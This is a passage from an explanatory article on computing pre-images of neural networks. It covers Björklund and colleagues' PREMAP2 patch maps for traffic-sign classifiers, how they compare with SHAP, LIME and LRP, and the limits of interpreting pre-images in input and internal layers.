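Because this network has only one input, plotting its output over a wider range would have shown most of this with less effort. The pre-image is more useful when there are too many inputs to plot, or when nobody knows how wide a range to plot. It can also prove that a network never produces certain outputs. Forets and Schilling found that the pre-image of y ≤ 0 is empty, so the network's output is positive for every real input.

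### Which part of an image matters

Björklund and colleagues use pre-images to improve on a common type of heat map. Researchers often cover one part of an image at a time and check whether the label changes, to find out which parts matter. The result can depend on what they cover it with, such as grey or a blurred version of the surroundings. Björklund and colleagues instead let a patch of 4 × 4 pixels take any colours and ask what share of all possible fillings keeps the label. A low share means that the patch matters. The shares for all 64 patches of a 32 × 32 pixel image form the map.

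The first example is a speed-limit sign, and the map slightly highlights a patch near the digit 5. This makes sense because other speed-limit signs differ from this one only in that digit.

This map shows the volume of each pre-image, which PREMAP2 estimates from random fillings, rather than the volume of the certified polytopes. The map therefore doesn't need PREMAP2's proofs, and running the network on 2,000 random fillings of each patch would give practically the same result. The proofs matter only for additional maps, which show how closely PREMAP2 could approximate each pre-image and how long this took.

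To test the method, Björklund and colleagues combined one traffic sign with three unrelated pictures into one image and trained a classifier to recognise the sign. A good explanation should rank the pixels in the sign's quadrant highest. On 20 new images, they compared their maps with those from three established methods, SHAP, LIME and LRP. SHAP and LIME hide parts of the image, while LRP traces the output back through the layers to individual pixels.

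Every pixel that the volume maps highlighted lay in the correct quadrant. In about a fifth of the explanations, however, no patch could change the label, so all patches had the same share and could not be ranked. For these cases, Björklund and colleagues used PREMAP2's running time as a second criterion. The results then came close to those of SHAP, the best of the three. LIME highlighted many irrelevant pixels, and LRP often highlighted edges, including some in the wrong quadrants.

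The second criterion is harder to interpret than the first. The time depends on how nonlinearly the network responds when the patch changes, which Björklund and colleagues link to the sign's distinguishing details. But changing a patch can switch many neurons on and off without changing the label. The test also checks only whether the highlighted pixels lie in the correct quarter of the image, so a map could pass while highlighting the wrong part of the sign.

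SHAP, LIME and LRP take a few seconds at most. PREMAP2 has a limit of ten minutes per patch, so a map with 64 patches could take more than ten hours. However, the values in the volume map have a direct interpretation, which importance scores from other methods lack. A value of 0.97 means that about 3 per cent of all fillings would change the label.

### Can anyone read a pre-image?

A pre-image written as a long list of polytopes may be no easier to understand than the network's weights. For the largest pixel changes that Zhang and colleagues tried on their digit classifier, PREMAP returned 563 polytopes. Each needs nine inequalities, one for every wrong label, and each inequality has 784 coefficients. This adds up to about four million numbers, compared with about 130,000 weights in the network. The list covers only images that closely resemble one particular digit.

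A program can still search such a list for dangerous inputs, but a person needs a shorter description. An approximation can provide one, as the two inequalities for each action of the cart-pole controller do, but it can also leave out most of the set, as Thrun's first ten rules for the robot arm do.

A pre-image can be hard to interpret even when it has few pieces. The cart-pole rules are readable because their four variables have names, such as the angle of the pole. A person would learn almost nothing from a single inequality with 3,072 colour values, even if it described the pre-image perfectly. For images, summarising the set, as the patch maps do, or looking at samples from it is more practical. Forets and Schilling suggest computing the pre-image of a small region around a decision boundary and sampling from it, to see whether inputs that are ambiguous for the network also look ambiguous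 to a person.

Summaries based on volume have the same weakness as the certified shares for traffic signs, because nearly all fillings of a patch look like noise. Weighting the fillings helps to some extent. When Björklund and colleagues gave less weight to patches brighter than the rest of a dark photograph, the map emphasised the area outside the sign even less. But if the weights favour a tiny part of the domain, such as fillings that look like real graffiti, the program wastes almost all its random samples. They warn that the estimates become unreliable when the effective sample size falls below about 1 per cent of the number of samples drawn.

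The methods also work only on small networks or narrow domains. A narrow domain is enough for many purposes. For example, an engineer investigating a wrong prediction wants to know about inputs similar to the one that produced it.

Another option is to compute the pre-image in an internal layer and leave out the earlier layers, which can make the set much simpler. In the example network, it takes at least three polytopes to describe the set of inputs with y ≥ 1. In terms of the hidden neurons' outputs h1 and h2, the same condition is h1 + h2 ≥ 1. Similarly, in the output space of the invertible network of Jacobsen and colleagues, all input images with the same scores form a flat subspace, and the inverse turns any point in it back into a picture.

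A simple pre-image in an internal layer can be misleading, though. In the last hidden layer of any ordinary classifier, the set of points that get a certain label is a polytope with one inequality for each other label, however complicated the network is. This polytope describes only the final step of the computation, and understanding it requires knowing what the hidden neurons respond to, which is again a question about pre-images. The polytope can also contain points that no input produces. In the example network, the point h1 = h2 = 2 satisfies h1 + h2 ≥ 1, but no input in the square produces it because h1 + h2 is never more than 2 there.

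The same question arises for the internal features of language models. Researchers often describe a feature by listing the texts that activate it most strongly, but these are only a few extreme members of a pre-image. The full pre-image would contain every prompt that activates the feature above some threshold, including prompts unrelated to its supposed meaning. PREMAP2 does not yet handle such models, and Björklund and colleagues list transformers as future work.
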